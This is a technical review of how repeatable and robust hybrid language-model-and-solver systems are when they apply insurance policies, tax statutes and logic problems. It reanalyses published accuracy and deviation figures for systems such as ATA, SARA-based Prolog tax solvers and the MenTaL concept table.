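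With 85 travel claims, one claim is worth 1.18 points, which is exactly the reasoning model's deviation. Its deviation would be this size if half of its runs got 55 claims right and the other half 57. ATA got 62 right every time, so it led by six claims in travel. It led by about one in electronics and was behind in dental. Differences of this size could easily be chance, and Peer and Stabinger say only that ATA without corrections is competitive.

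### Where the zeros come from

The prover does not fully explain ATA's zero deviations, because Flash alone, without reasoning, also had a deviation of zero in electronics and dental. Its deviation of 0.55 in travel is what a single claim would cause if it were decided correctly in one run out of three. Switching off the reasoning therefore removed nearly all of the measured variation without a prover. But it also made the model much less accurate, and its 51% accuracy in travel is no better than chance if about half the claims deserved payment.

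ATA combines the stability of short answers with accuracy close to that of a reasoning model. It was 13 to 22 points more accurate than Flash alone without reasoning. Not all of this gain comes from the prover, because ATA also used rules written by a larger model and asked Flash many narrow questions instead of one broad one.

The deviations are for overall accuracy, which stays the same if changed decisions cancel out. Two runs that each get 62 of 85 claims right could disagree on as many as 46. However, gains and losses would have to balance exactly in every run and all three domains, which is unlikely if many decisions were changing, so ATA probably changed few or none. If it changed none of the 235 decisions in travel and electronics, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.3% on its flip rate.

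The zeros also exclude any variation from writing the rules. Peer and Stabinger don't report what happens when Gemini formalizes the same policy a second time. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) ran rule extraction five times on 90 paragraphs of a lending policy. Each run found between 34 and 36 rules. Of the 37 distinct rules, 33 appeared in every run, including all 16 that an expert considered critical. This is fairly stable, but it measures only whether a rule appeared, and two versions of the same rule can differ in their conditions. A second draft of the travel rules might have changed ATA's accuracy by several points.

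Even extracting formal statements from short texts isn't always repeatable. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) tested a system that turns sentences about access rights into formal rules, running it on a local server at temperature zero with a fixed seed. Over three runs on 234 sentences, the number of exactly correct translations differed by up to two. The server handled requests in parallel, so differences in how they were batched may be the cause. An insurer can't control how ATA's hosted model batches requests, so the zeros observed for ATA aren't guaranteed to recur.

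### Reworded claims

The test of perturbation stability used three paraphrases of every travel claim, written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reasoning model's standard deviation rose from 1.18 to 1.47 points, and ATA's from 0.0 to 0.15.

How large the difference looks depends on the comparison. The totals, 1.47 and 0.15, make the reasoning model look ten times as sensitive to wording, but most of its 1.47 was there before anyone changed a word. Slides from a talk a month later, Peer's *Autonomous Trustworthy Agents (ATA)* (2025), give 0.3 and 0.2, apparently the rounded increases, which makes the two systems look almost equal. But standard deviations can't simply be subtracted. If wording and chance act independently, their variances add up, and the part due to wording is

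$$\sqrt{1.47^2-1.18^2}\approx 0.88$$

By this calculation, wording affected the reasoning model about six times as much as it affected ATA. However, 0.88 points is only three quarters of one claim.

ATA's 0.15 is harder to interpret because it can't be converted into a number of changed decisions. If a single claim out of 85 changed under one of three or four wordings, the standard deviation would be at least 0.5 points. The reported figure must come from some other calculation, perhaps an average of several deviations, but Peer and Stabinger don't explain how they calculated it.

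The paraphrases were probably also easier to read than real letters, because a strong language model tends to produce clean, orderly text when asked to paraphrase. Peer and Stabinger describe no test with typing errors or missing details, and no check that the paraphrases kept the meaning. The result suggests that ATA handles clean rewording well, but it is little evidence of how ATA would handle muddled letters.

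### Four models and one set of rules

An insurer may have to replace its language model when the supplier withdraws it. Peer and Stabinger tested such a replacement on the travel claims by swapping Gemini 2.5 Flash for three other models. As far as the paper shows, they kept the formalized rules and changed only the model that reads the claims.

| Model | ATA | ATA with corrected rules | Model alone |
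|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.94% | 87.17% | 65.88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.59% | 83.53% | 76.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.24% | 80.25% | 63.53% |
| GPT-5 | 70.59% | 84.71% | 68.75% |
| Standard deviation | 1.07 | 2.49 | 4.89 |

In the last column, GPT-4.1 has no built-in reasoning, while the other three models used theirs. This difference matters little, because the deviation of the models deciding alone is still 4.49 without GPT-4.1. That figure uses the paper's formula, which divides by the number of models instead of one less than that number.

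Most of that deviation comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was more than ten points better than Flash, a change an insurer is unlikely to object to. ATA gained nothing from the stronger model, probably because mistakes in the rules limited its accuracy whichever model read the claims. After the rules were corrected, the choice of model mattered more, and the deviation rose from 1.07 to 2.49. More complete rules use more facts, so differences in how the models read a claim can affect the decision in more places.

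The results also depend on which models are tested. In a separate test, Peer and Stabinger ran the corrected rules with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a still smaller model, and accuracy fell to 76.19%. Including this result would raise the corrected system's deviation from 2.49 to 3.81. There is no matching figure for Flash-Lite deciding alone, so it can't be added to the last column. Fixed rules seem to make a change of model less disruptive, but an insurer that switches to a weak model can still lose eleven points of accuracy.

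Several of these scores correspond to totals of fewer than 85 claims. GPT-4.1's 80.25%, for example, is 65 out of 81. The most likely reason is that some claims produced no answer and were left out of the calculation. If the four missing claims counted as wrong, GPT-4.1's accuracy would be 76.5%.

### Twelve more correct decisions

Correcting the rules had a much larger effect than repeating or rewording the claims. Peer and Stabinger compared every rule in the travel policy with its formal version and repaired the differences, without using any of the test claims. Adding missing clauses raised accuracy by 4.71 percentage points, adding missing predicates by 4.82, and clarifying ambiguous definitions by 4.70. Together, the corrections raised accuracy from 72.94% to 87.17%, or about 12 more correct decisions out of 85, while the reasoning model's run-to-run deviation amounted to one claim.

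Much of this gain came from correcting errors that the translation had introduced. The missing clauses were in the original policy, where a model deciding alone could read them. A better comparison is with the best model deciding alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the corrected system beat by about 11 points, or nine claims. This comparison still favours ATA, because Gemini didn't get the expert's clarified definitions of the ambiguous terms. The expert could have added them to its prompt, but Peer and Stabinger didn't test that.

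They also infer from the steady gains that rules can be corrected independently. The evidence is thin because they report only one sequence of corrections. Rules in a policy often interact. For example, if an expert adds a missing exclusion but overlooks an exception to it, the system will start rejecting claims it used to pay correctly.

In their abstract, Peer and Stabinger attribute perfect determinism to the corrected system, but their results report zero run-to-run deviation for the uncorrected one and give no deviation for the corrected one. The corrected system's accuracy of 87.17% also doesn't match a whole number of correct decisions on 85 claims, since 74 would be 87.06%. The score may be an average of runs that differed slightly, or it may leave out some claims.

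Both authors work for Otera, the company behind ATA, and they corrected the rules themselves. They know the system's logic better than an insurer's staff would, so other people might find fewer errors or introduce new ones. They tried the corrections only on the travel policy. The claims are private, so outsiders can't repeat the test on the same data.

### Newer models and other rulebooks

The models in ATA date from 2025, but newer ones still make many mistakes on insurance claims. *InsClaimBench* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 3,780 synthetic claims for car, property and health insurance. Deciding alone, the models got 74% to 80% of payout decisions right. Human experts got about 97% right on a sample.

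The benchmark also had the models judge each rule in a separate request, much as ATA handles one predicate at a time. GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 95.48% of these judgments, but each claim needed about 23, and it got them all right for only 36.90% of claims. Independent errors at that rate would give about 35%. A prover using these judgments would therefore have received at least one wrong input for most claims, although many of those errors might not have changed the decision.

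*InsClaimBench* also measures how much a model's reading of one fact depends on the rest of the file. It changed selected facts in a claim and checked the judgments that should have stayed the same. Between 3% and 7% of the rule judgments changed anyway, depending on the model. When the models answered broader questions directly, such as whether the cause of the loss qualified, between 6% and 16% of the answers that should have stayed the same changed. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs, because the comparison does not include repeated runs on identical files.

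This supports ATA's use of narrow questions, but even a 3% rate adds up when a rule combines many facts. At that rate, a claim that met ten independent conditions would lose its coverage 26% of the time. ATA's near-zero deviations suggest that its travel claims depended on fewer or easier facts, or that changes cancelled each other out.

Other systems avoid this problem by starting from structured facts instead of a letter. In *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning* (2025), a model writes a Prolog rule for one section of a health insurance policy, using a fixed list of claim facts that will be supplied with each query. In *Accurate Legal Reasoning at Scale*, Sójka and Kowalczyk (2026) had a model translate four commercial contracts, including a health coverage agreement, into graphs of rules that a program can execute. The model translated each contract once, and legal engineers checked the result.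 On 100 synthetic events under the health coverage agreement, their system was always right, while GPT-5.2 with medium reasoning effort, which reread the contract for each event, was right on 91%.

Across the four contracts, the system made only two errors in 400 events. Both came from the small language model that connects each query to the rules, which chose the wrong clause in one case and passed on incomplete facts in the other. The events came with their facts already stated, such as a patient's age or a shipment's weight, so the results show that fixed rules work well once the facts are known. They don't test whether a model would extract the same facts from two versions of a letter. The contracts are private, and the authors work for the company that built the system.

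*Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules* (Nair, Lipka and Daly, 2026) is the closest later test of ATA's design, and it uses public benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.7 translated four rulebooks once for the solver Clingo. A second model then extracted the facts from each query without seeing the rules. To test robustness, a model reworded every query in six ways, including a longer version, one with misleading context and one in a frustrated tone, and another model checked that the meaning had stayed the same. The table shows accuracy on original and reworded queries for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI.

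| Task | Model alone: original | Model alone: reworded | Hybrid: original | Hybrid: reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline baggage fees | 38% | 27% | 100% | 98% |
| Income tax | 7% | 0% | 31% | 29% |
| Basketball player transfers | 25% | 22% | 48% | 46% |
| Workplace conduct | 95% | 94% | 96% | 93% |

On baggage fees, the hybrid system got every original query right, so every error on a reworded query is a changed decision, and its flip rate per rewording was about 2%. The model alone lost 11 points of accuracy on the same queries. This is much clearer evidence of stability under perturbation than ATA's results, which amount to fractions of a claim.

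The other rows are less favourable. On player transfers, both systems lost two or three points. On workplace conduct, where the model has to judge whether a situation breaks a simple rule, the hybrid lost slightly more than the model alone. Nair and colleagues conclude that a solver adds little when extracting the facts already requires the difficult judgment. In a travel policy, some facts, such as the date of a booking, are easy to extract, but others, such as whether an illness was serious enough to prevent travel, require judgment.

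The tax comparison is also unfair to the model working alone. Its visible answers averaged 28 tokens, too few to write out a tax calculation, and it got only 7% of the original queries right, so its accuracy could not fall much further. On both tax and baggage fees, the hybrid's outputs were much longer than those of the model alone, so shorter outputs probably do not explain the hybrid's stability on baggage fees, unless the token count leaves out hidden reasoning.

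With the hybrid system, all four language models that Nair and colleagues tested scored 31% on the original tax queries, including the eight-billion-parameter Granite-4.1 and the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. This is probably because the shared tax rules were incomplete or wrong, so better reading couldn't help. Nair and colleagues acknowledge gaps in some of their translations.

Reading errors still occurred, and the solver could magnify them. In one tax query, Granite-4.1 copied gross receipts of $29,314 as $29,114, a $200 error. The solver used the wrong figure to calculate business profit and self-employment tax, and the final result was off by $1,956.

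## Tax bills computed in Prolog

Tax is a harder test of stability than a covered-or-not decision, because a change in almost any amount on a return changes the bill. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2026) had language models compute tax bills in three ways: alone, with a solver and rules the model wrote anew for each case, and with a solver and rules people had written in advance. This experiment comes closer than ATA's insurance tests to separating the effect of a solver from that of fixed rules. ATA's tests couldn't separate them because they had no version in which the model rewrote the rules for every claim.

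The cases come from SARA, a dataset that Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2020) describe in *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering*. They simplified nine sections of US federal tax law and wrote 276 cases about whether a provision applies and 100 about how much tax a person owes. They translated every section and case into Prolog by hand, and the resulting program answers every case correctly. Jurayj and colleagues used the 100 cases about amounts and counted a tax bill as correct only if it matched the true one to the nearest dollar.

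### One case in three forms

Suppose Alice and Bob got married on January 24th, 1993, and divorced in 2015. In 2017 Alice earned $30,000. How much tax does she have to pay for that year? The marriage comes from the dataset's documentation, and the rest is invented. Under the statutes, a divorced person counts as unmarried. An unmarried person with a taxable income between $22,100 and $53,500 pays $3,315 plus 28% of the excess over $22,100. Ignoring deductions, Alice owes

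$$3{,}315+0.28\times(30{,}000-22{,}100)=5{,}527$$

In direct calculation, the model reads all nine sections, the case and the question as plain text, and answers with an amount. It has to find the right provisions, apply them in the right order and do the arithmetic itself.

In per-case formalization, the model reads the same text but writes a Prolog program that contains both the rules and the facts. One of its rules might be

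```prolog
tax(P, 2017, T) :- unmarried(P, 2017), income(P, 2017, I),
    I > 22100, I =< 53500, T is 3315 + 0.28 * (I - 22100).
```

A Prolog engine then runs the program. If it produces no usable result within ten seconds, the system abstains. The engine does the arithmetic correctly, but the language model writes the rules and all the names. On its next attempt, the model might omit a deduction, or write `income` in one line and `earnings` in another, so that a rule never applies.

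With fixed statutes, the engine loads the hand-written rules and the model writes only the facts, in a vocabulary of 61 predicates. The marriage becomes

```prolog
marriage_(m1).
agent_(m1, alice).
agent_(m1, bob).
start_(m1, "1993-01-24").
```

Each event gets a name, here `m1`, and separate statements record who took part and when. The model adds similar statements for the divorce and the income, and the Prolog engine then runs the query `tax(alice,2017,Amount)`. OpenAI's o4-mini also picks five similar cases from the other 99, and the prompt includes them with their hand-written translations.

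### How often two attempts agreed

To catch unreliable bills, Jurayj and colleagues had five models solve each of 100 cases twice with the same method, and accepted an answer only if both attempts produced the same amount. They report how many accepted answers were correct and how many were incorrect. Adding the two gives the number of cases in which the attempts agreed, which is also TARa@2 as a percentage. The paper doesn't report these sums, but they can be calculated from its tables.

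| Model | Direct calculation | Per-case formalization | Fixed statutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82 | 36 | 90 |
| GPT-4.1 | 55 | 31 | 86 |
| o3 | 58 | 74 | 82 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 31 | 13 | 82 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78 | 21 | 23 |

Compared with direct calculation, adding a solver with per-case formalization lowered agreement for every model except o3, while adding one with fixed statutes raised it for every model except DeepSeek-R1. Both arrangements used the same Prolog engine, so the engine alone can't explain the improvement. GPT-5's gain of eight cases could be chance, but the gains of 24 to 51 cases for the other three models are too large to be chance.

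The two attempts were independent samples, so a system using greedy decoding would probably repeat its answers more often. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing the three methods than for predicting how many bills would change if a working tax service computed them again.

With fixed statutes, the model also had much less to write than in per-case formalization, which leaves fewer chances for two attempts to diverge, and it had five solved cases to imitate. Jurayj and colleagues did not test direct calculation with solved cases in the prompt, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the rules, the examples or the shorter output. GPT-4.1 performed well with five randomly chosen cases, but substantially better with cases similar to the one being solved.

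The similar cases may have been unusually helpful. Holzenberger and colleagues made the 100 tax cases by combining pairs of the yes-or-no cases, so two tax cases may share part of their story, and a retrieved example could contain half of the translation the model needs. A real taxpayer's case will rarely have such a close match among the stored examples.

### Programs that did not run

A program that fails to run counts as a disagreement in the agreement figures. Direct calculation always produced an amount, so this lowers only the figures for the two solver methods. In single attempts, GPT-5's per-case programs gave an answer in 66 of 100 cases, and DeepSeek-V3's in 54. Low agreement could therefore mean that the programs often failed to run rather than that they produced different bills.

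The published counts allow a rough estimate of how often two of GPT-5's programs agreed when both ran. If the programs fail on the same cases every time, both run in 66 cases, and the 36 agreements are 55% of those. If the failures are independent, both run in about $0.66^2$, or 44%, of cases, and the 36 agreements are 83% of those. The true rate is probably between the two, since some cases are harder to translate than others.

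| Model | Direct calculation | Per-case, if both programs ran | Fixed statutes, if both programs ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82% | 55–83% | 95–100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 55% | 44–63% | 91–95% |
| o3 | 58% | 82–91% | 87–93% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 31% | 24–45% | 85–89% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78% | 44–91% | 41–73% |

For every model except o3, the range for per-case formalization includes the figure for direct calculation, so we can't tell whether formalizing each case made the bills themselves less repeatable or only made the programs fail. Someone who left out failed programs could truthfully report that per-case formalization was about as stable as direct calculation, even though a taxpayer would often get no answer.

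The advantage of fixed statutes does not depend on this choice. For four of the models, even the lower end of the range is well above the figure for direct calculation. These ranges may be slightly too favorable to both solver methods, because cases that run twice are probably easier than average.

### The DeepSeek-R1 exception

DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model that shares its base with DeepSeek-V3. When the models calculated the bills directly in a single attempt, R1 got 74 right and V3 got 22. But with fixed statutes, R1 got 40 right and V3 got 78. R1 failed to produce an answer in 44 cases, compared with four for V3, which explains much of R1's low agreement.

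Jurayj and colleagues offer two explanations. Reasoning models learn to work through problems step by step, so they may try to do the reasoning meant for Prolog instead of copying out the facts accurately. The position of the case may also matter. When the model writes out the facts, the case is between the long Prolog statutes and the model's own long reasoning, and models often make poor use of information in the middle of a long text.

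Both explanations should also apply to o3, yet it got 81 bills right with fixed statutes, only six fewer than GPT-4.1, its non-reasoning counterpart in the paper. The paper states that non-reasoning models consistently do better with fixed statutes, but a reasoning model built on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 got 47 bills right, while the ordinary model got 42. Among the Llama models, the reasoning version fell from 70 to 29.

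Later results also suggest a weakness of particular models. *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models and the same hand-written rules. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, both reasoning models, got 87.5% of the tax amounts right, and GPT-4.1 got 81.3%.

### What a wrong bill costs

Jurayj and colleagues also converted the results into money. If $y$ is the tax a person owes and $\hat y$ the amount the system computes, the cost of a case is

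$$\text{cost}=\begin{cases}\hat y-y & \text{if the bill is too high}\\ 0.2\,(y-\hat y) & \text{if it is too low by more than }\max(\$5{,}000,\ 0.1y)\\ \$270 & \text{if the system abstains}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A bill that is too high costs the whole overpayment, and one that is far too low brings a 20% penalty under US law. The $270 is the average American's cost of filing a return, according to the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The average cost over all cases is the break-even price, the least a provider could charge if it paid for its own mistakes. This price excludes the cost of running the model, which was under $1 per question.

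A system that always abstains has a break-even price of $270. GPT-5 with fixed statutes had the lowest break-even price, $15.78, in a single attempt. GPT-5 calculating directly got 76 of 100 bills right, but its errors raised its break-even price to $299.11, slightly more than that of always abstaining.

GPT-5's five abstentions account for $13.50 of the $15.78 average cost, and its nine wrong bills account for the other $2.28. Requiring two attempts to agree raised the average to $29.28, because the system then abstained in ten cases. The number of wrong bills fell from nine to six, but they still added $2.28, so the three errors that the check removed had apparently cost nothing.

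The check helped GPT-4.1 much more. It raised the model's abstentions from five to 14, which added $24.30 per case, but cut the cost of its errors from $234.49 to $2.28, so its price fell from $247.99 to $40.08. In Jurayj and colleagues' table, the check nearly doubles the price for GPT-5, although their discussion credits the lowest price to a system with this check.

An abstention costs $270, so it saves money only if errors in the bill it replaces would have cost more than that on average. For a bill with a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, the average error would have to cost more than $2,700. Whether a given check saves money therefore depends heavily on a few large mistakes. The true bills in SARA average about $82,000, with a median of about $17,000 and a maximum of over $2 million, so one wealthy household can largely determine the result. The 90% margin of error on GPT-4.1's $247.99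 was ±$342.

The price is also a poor measure of stability. A bill that is $4,000 too low costs nothing under the formula, so two attempts could produce bills $4,000 apart without affecting the price.

### Who writes the statutes

The break-even price also does not include the work of translating the statutes. The nine simplified sections form a tree with 193 parts, and Holzenberger and colleagues wrote a Prolog rule for each subsection. They note that this requires experts and that small mistakes can cause catastrophic failure. The method also needs cases that people have already translated. Jurayj and colleagues call the reliance on statutes translated by hand "a constraining assumption", but point out that others have encoded the French tax code and that private American companies build similar programs into their tax software.

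Without hand-written statutes, the lowest price in the experiment was $47.43 per return, for o3 with per-case formalization. Using hand-written statutes with GPT-5 would save about $32 per return. If translating and checking the statutes cost $1 million, the savings would cover that cost after roughly 32,000 returns. That is a small number for a national tax service, but legislators change tax law often, so someone would have to keep the rules current.

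Language models can now do part of the translation. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and Wei, 2026) formalized tax forms and their instructions, which already lay out the calculation cell by cell. The most advanced model alone was 66% accurate. The paper's system also checked individual cells against human-written returns and repaired the errors it found. It then got every cell right on 51 returns it had not used before, which puts the 95% upper bound on the share of faulty returns at 5.7%. This approach reduces the manual work, but people still had to produce the returns used for comparison.

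### New amounts, new rates and new wording

Running the same case twice does not show what happens when the case changes. Kordjamshidi and colleagues changed the amounts in SARA's cases by up to 30% and changed numbers in the statutes, both in the text and in the Prolog code. They also paraphrased the cases that need no calculation. The table averages their results over the 12 models they tested.

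| Test | Direct: original | Direct: changed | Fixed statutes: original | Fixed statutes: changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax amount, new amounts and statutes | 58% | 50% | 83% | 80% |
| Yes or no with calculation, new amounts and statutes | 93% | 78% | 94% | 92% |
| Yes or no without calculation, paraphrased | 89% | 88% | 79% | 79% |

When the numbers changed, accuracy fell less on average with fixed statutes, but some individual losses were large. Even with the hand-written rules, o4-mini fell from 85% to 70% on tax amounts. Direct calculation lost 15 points on yes-or-no questions, perhaps partly because the new test was harder. Its false statements gave amounts only 1 to 5% away from the correct ones, so rough arithmetic was no longer enough to reject them.

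Paraphrasing made almost no difference to the accuracy of either method, and on those questions direct calculation was about ten points more accurate than using the solver. Questions such as whether someone counts as a dependent leave little arithmetic for a solver to do. Nair and colleagues found the same pattern with rules on workplace conduct. The comparison covers only accuracy, so individual decisions may still have changed, with new errors offsetting new correct answers.

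The models may also have been trained on SARA, which has been public since 2020. Kordjamshidi and colleagues asked models to pick out the original text of a case from reworded copies. After correction for guessing, Gemini 3 Pro scored about 90% and GPT-4.1 between 31% and 37%. A model that has memorized a bill will tend to repeat it, so some of the agreement in direct calculation may come from memorization and would not carry over to a new taxpayer.

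Their summary of the earlier tax experiment mistakenly reports that GPT-5 got 50 bills right using hand-written rules. That figure comes from a check that counted an answer only if per-case formalization and fixed statutes produced the same amount. With fixed statutes alone, GPT-5 got 86 right.

### Two readings of one section

Real tax law contains difficulties that Holzenberger and colleagues removed from SARA's statutes. Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz studied one of them in *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency in the Internal Revenue Code* (November 2025). Section 121 of the US tax code exempts up to $250,000 of the profit from selling a home, or $500,000 for a married couple. People who have to move before living in the home for two years can get a reduced exemption.

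In one example, a husband has owned and lived in a house since 1996. His wife moves in when they marry in January 1999, and they sell a year later because her job moves. If the couple add up their separate limits, he gets his full $250,000 and she gets half of hers, for a total of $375,000. If they instead halve the joint limit, they get $250,000. The tax code section requires them to reduce the "applicable" limit but doesn't make clear which limit that is.

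Yadamsuren and colleagues asked GPT-4o to find this inconsistency with three different prompts. It succeeded only with the prompt that quoted the ambiguous phrase, and adding Prolog rules to the prompts did not raise the number of successes. A separate Prolog program found a conflict in every tested scenario where the two readings differed and in none where they agreed. It gave the same results when they ran it again.

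This is very weak evidence about the stability of either system, since one success in three tries is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. The three prompts also differed in content, from a general search to a question about one phrase, so the results don't test the effect of rewording. The researchers ran each prompt only once because repeated runs in a pilot had differed only in style, so the results don't measure repeatability either. If anything, the pilot suggests that GPT-4o was fairly repeatable on this task.

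The Prolog program also had a large advantage because its programmers already knew the answer. An early version encoded only one of the two readings, so it could not detect the conflict. The programmers then used GPT-5 to compare it with legal scholar Sarah Lawsky's existing model of the same section, and corrected four faults, including the missing reading. After that, the program only had to compute both amounts and compare them.

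A model that formalizes Section 121 separately for each case could add up the separate limits for one couple and halve the joint limit for the next, so their exemptions would differ by $125,000 on identical facts. The IRS has since settled by regulation that couples add up their separate limits.

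## Logic problems reworded before translation

Per-case formalization can go wrong on Section 121 because the section has two defensible readings. It can also go wrong on a text with only one reading, if the text uses two words for the same thing. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) built a test of this second failure in *Are LLMs Reliable Translators of Logical Reasoning Across Lexically Diversified Contexts?* The test is called SoLT in the version published at the WWW 2026 conference. Its results are the strongest evidence that a hybrid system can be fragile to wording.

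### One concept, two symbols

Suppose a problem states that Mia is a student, that every student has a library card, and that everyone with a library card can borrow books. A correct translation is

$$\text{Student}(\text{mia}),\quad \forall x:\ \text{Student}(x)\rightarrow\text{Card}(x),\quad \forall x:\ \text{Card}(x)\rightarrow\text{Borrow}(x)$$

and a prover derives in two steps that Mia can borrow books. Now suppose the second sentence mentions "the pupil" instead of "the student", and the model writes

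$$\forall x:\ \text{Pupil}(x)\rightarrow\text{Card}(x)$$

The prover treats `Student` and `Pupil` as unrelated symbols. No premise states that Mia is a pupil, so the first step fails and the prover finds no proof. Adding the premise that all students are pupils, which a human reader supplies without noticing, would fix this.

This is symbol drift, which Li and colleagues measure with the symbol dispersion score. If $V$ is the set of concepts and $f(v)$ the set of symbols that the translation uses for concept $v$, then

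$$\text{SDS}=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v\in V}\big(|f(v)|-1\big)$$

The reworded problem has three concepts: being a student, having a card and borrowing books. The first has two symbols and the others have one each, so the score is $(1+0+0)/3$, or 0.33. If every concept had a single symbol, the score would be zero.

The score weights all splits equally, although a split in a premise that the proof doesn't need is harmless. It also doesn't detect the opposite error, in which a model uses one symbol for two different relations. For example, a model that used the same symbol for siblings and cousins would score zero, even though the prover could then derive false conclusions.

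### How the problems were reworded

Most logic tests don't reveal symbol drift because they use the same word for a concept each time. Li and colleagues reworded problems from five such tests, including FOLIO, which experts wrote, and ProofWriter and ProntoQA, which programs generated. A language model found concepts that were mentioned more than once and reworded some of the mentions by changing words, phrases or whole sentences. A filter then compared each new sentence with the original, using a model that turns sentences into lists of numbers, and kept only those with a similarity above 0.90.

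SoLT leaves part of each problem in its original wording. An earlier version of the paper, which called the test SCALe, includes a prompt that tells the model to leave the first three sentences alone and replace five frequent phrases in the rest. One of its puzzles introduces a tractor and a motorcycle, then states that the farm vehicle is newer than the two-wheeler. Replacing "tractor" everywhere would have left only one name for the tractor. SoLT is therefore a stress test for one weakness, failing to recognize two names for the same thing, and it is probably harsher than the clean paraphrases that barely affected the insurance system ATA.

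A similarity filter can miss changes in meaning, since words like "sister" and "cousin" appear in similar sentences. Three annotators with PhD-level expertise therefore compared 100 pairs of problems from each test. In the earlier version, their average ratings for preserved logic were between 4.3 and 4.9 out of 5, and language models gave similar ratings. People also solved 200 problems in both wordings, with each participant seeing only one wording of a problem. They got about 94% right in one wording and 96% in the other, so lost meaning can't explain the much larger drops in the language models' accuracy.

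It is unclear which problems produced the ProntoQA scores. ProntoQA's original problems use invented nouns such as "wumpus", which have no synonyms. The earlier version of the paper replaced these nouns with names for household objects, which produced sentences such as "Every that place for relieving oneself is a refrigerator". The later version describes a different replacement, but both versions report the same largest improvement, 40.74 points, which the later one lists under ProntoQA.

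### GPT-4's losses

In a pilot with GPT-4, Li and colleagues tested one kind of change at a time. Describing a thing instead of naming it, as in "farm vehicle", lowered average accuracy by 27 points. Synonyms lowered it by 22 points, changes in the part of speech by 13, and changes in sentence structure by 11. The changes that gave things new names lowered accuracy the most, which fits symbol drift, but the drop from changing sentence structure suggests that drift isn't the only problem.

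In the main experiment, GPT-4 translated each problem after seeing five solved examples, and a solver derived the answer. The table also includes results for MenTaL, a remedy in which the model keeps a table of concepts while translating.

| Test | Original | Reworded | Original, with concept table | Reworded, with concept table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 73.83% | 44.17% | 78.17% | 68.33% |
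| ProntoQA | 90.50% | 46.39% | 98.02% | 87.13% |
| ProofWriter, with Prover9 | 95.48% | 65.38% | 97.86% | 91.76% |

Averaged over the six combinations of test and solver, GPT-4's accuracy without the concept table fell from 88% to 57% after rewording, and DeepSeek-V3's fell from 86% to 49%. The paper describes accuracy as dropping "from 0.51 to 0.24", but its tables show that these figures must be the largest and smallest losses, not the average accuracies before and after rewording.

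The loss of accuracy on ProntoQA means that at least 44% of the problems went from right to wrong. The share of answers that changed could be higher, because average accuracy can hide changes. Li and colleagues don't report how often answers changed when the same text was sent again at their temperature of 0.2, but random variation alone would be unlikely to lower accuracy this much.

Several results suggest that symbol drift is a main cause. GPT-4's dispersion score on ProofWriter with Prover9 rose from 0.01 to 0.30 after rewording. Accuracy fell steadily as Li and colleagues reworded more sentences. On most tests, the translations ran about as often as before, but more of them had the wrong logic.

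The exception was a set of ordering puzzles, whose solver requires the program to declare every variable before using it. When the model declared `tractor` and then wrote `FarmVehicle`, the program stopped with an error. An error is better than a silent failure because a system can detect it and try again or send the case to a person.

The practical harm from drift depends on what happens when the prover finds no proof. If an insurer sends such cases to staff, drift would mostly add to their workload. In ATA, a claim without a proof is "not covered", so drift could cause a valid claim to be denied. The earlier version excluded problems whose correct answer is "unknown" from the tests that used Prover9, because the prover also returns "unknown" after many mistranslations. Including them would probably have made the losses smaller, since a broken chain gives the right answer to these problems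 by accident.

### A table of concepts

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to map synonyms to the same predicate. Li and colleagues added this instruction and included synonyms in the solved examples, but neither accuracy nor the dispersion score improved significantly.

Checking the translation afterwards didn't help much either. Logic-LM++, an extension of Logic-LM that revises its translation in several rounds, got 47% of the reworded FOLIO problems right with GPT-4, compared with 44% for plain translation. A method that splits a problem into parts and translates them separately got 38%.

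With MenTaL, the model builds the table as it reads. Each row holds one concept, the expressions the text uses for it, and a single symbol. When the model meets a new expression, it can do one of the following:

- If the expression means the same as one in the table, the model reuses that symbol. "Pupil" joins the row for "student".
- If the concept is new, the model adds a row.
- If the expression partly overlaps with an existing concept, the model breaks it up. "Popular show" becomes $\text{Popular}(x)\wedge\text{Show}(x)$, so it still connects to statements about shows in general.

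The model then corrects any earlier formulas that the change affects. The instruction to be consistent probably failed because it didn't include a step for comparing new expressions with earlier ones. After writing `Student`, a model can write `Pupil` many lines later without checking whether it already has a symbol for the concept. The table makes the model check each time. Li and colleagues didn't test this explanation separately.

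The concept table recovered most of the lost accuracy and brought GPT-4's dispersion score on ProofWriter with Prover9 down to 0.04. But it also improved the results on the original problems, so the fair comparison is between the last two columns. With the concept table, rewording still lowered GPT-4's accuracy by about 10 points on FOLIO, 11 on ProntoQA and 6 on ProofWriter. In a manual analysis of ProofWriter errors, about half disappeared because the symbols had become consistent, while most of the rest came from mistakes in translating logical relations.

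MenTaL also uses 2.1 times as many output tokens. Longer outputs give two runs more chances to diverge, so the table could improve perturbation stability while somewhat reducing repeat stability.

Smaller models struggled to follow the method from examples alone. With the concept table, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the original FOLIO problems fell from 43% to 24%, often because its output was in the wrong format. Li and colleagues then trained it on 600 translations by larger models, with or without concept tables. The table below shows the trained model's accuracy on reworded problems.

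| Test | No extra training | Trained on ordinary translations | Trained on translations with concept tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 10.47% | 12.53% | 40.43% |
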